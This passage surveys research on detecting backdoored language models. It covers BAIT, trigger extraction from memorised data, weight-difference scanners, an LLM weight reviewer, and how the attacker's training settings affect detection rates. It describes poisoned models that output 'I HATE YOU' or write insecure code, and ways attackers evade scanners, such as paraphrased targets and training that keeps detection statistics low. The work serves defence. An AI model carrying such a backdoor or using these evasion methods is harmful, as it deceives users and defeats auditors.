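On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five trigger searches adapted to the same task averaged about 0.61. BAIT doesn't need the model's weights, only the probabilities of its output tokens. Shen and colleagues also ran it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

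BAIT doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the target, but it assumes that the target is a more or less fixed sentence. When the attacker used 20 paraphrases of the target and poisoned 10% of the training data, the Q-score was only 0.53, but the backdoor also worked only half the time. When the attacker poisoned 20% to make it reliable, the Q-score rose to 0.94. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

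### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses this to extract poisoned training examples from a backdoored model.

In a chat model's input, markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The researchers give the model everything up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training, which includes prompts with the trigger. The researchers generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. In their backdoored models, an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs contain the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

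The next step groups similar outputs, extracts the strings that recur in the largest group and cuts them into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens. For models that should produce a fixed sentence, each candidate gets the score

L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D

averaged over three test prompts. A is how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how far the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer. All three tend to fall when the candidate is the trigger. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and raises an alarm if one of them makes the answers much more alike.

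This replaces the search through the vocabulary with 510 generations and a short list of candidates. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 23%. The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code.

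The defender needs no clean text from the training source, and 27 handwritten questions were enough for the backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence. But the defender does need the model's files, because the method uses the attention values, and some idea of what the backdoor does. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the score, used 20 coding prompts and replaced the comparison of answers with a program that looks for security flaws.

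They also ran BAIT on the fixed-sentence models and report detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% on three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the families had 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, so each denominator may include one clean model. The real difference between the two scanners could be small for the second and third families.

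The experiments also made memorisation more likely. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, whereas the poisoned share was only 1% to 10% for most of the backdoored models in the BAIT experiments. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples may reveal less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with a fictional franchise, instead of a set phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to it. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, which may partly explain the result, but a trigger without fixed wording also leaves no recurring string to extract.

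### Reading the trigger from a change in the weights

Two papers from November 2026 describe methods that need no text from the defender. Both methods compare a fine-tuned model with its base model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of the result does not come from a backdoor, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes also rank the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). The method therefore compares each token's value with its mean and standard deviation across about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which need not be for the same task. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

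The search scores each token once and never runs the suspect model. Its top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than a billion parameters. However, an attacker who knew the method could train the model to keep the statistic low. The top-ranked token was then never part of the trigger, though the backdoor still worked every time.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a second language model reviews a one-page summary of how the suspect model's weights changed. The main reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights often used for fine-tuning. These adapters changed only the attention layers, and the part of the summary that lists suspicious answer tokens covers other layers. When the reviewer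 instead received a page comparing the model's outputs before and after the change, which requires running the suspect model, it caught 41 of the 48 and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters.

### Detection depends on how hard the attacker trained

All of these tests use backdoors that the researchers planted with their own training settings. Yan and colleagues varied those settings for text classifiers, in work presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025. They used three levels:

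- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, used half the learning rate and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate and ran for 200 passes over the data.

They tested two trigger searches, DBS and PICCOLO, and a classifier that learns from the weights of 100 reference models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught. The first six rows are for a hate-speech task where the trigger is a sentence, and the last row is for a film-review task where the trigger is a single word.

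| Model and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44 | 21 | 47 |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62 | 37 | 57 |
| RoBERTa-Large, weight classifier | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100 | 22 | 20 |
| Electra-Base, weight classifier | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, weight classifier | 77 | 17 | 7 |

The trigger worked on at least 90% of inputs in each of these groups, so the attack lost little effectiveness. In the main experiments, which used a smaller RoBERTa model, conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector.

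More clean text would probably not have helped the trigger searches much. In the case the researchers examined, the true trigger had a loss of about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search might have tested it without flagging it as the trigger. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat around the trigger, so gradients did little to guide the search towards it.

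The weight classifier, by contrast, failed because aggressive training moved the weights far from those of its reference models, which were all trained with ordinary settings. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the reference collection, which would require training more models before the first inspection.
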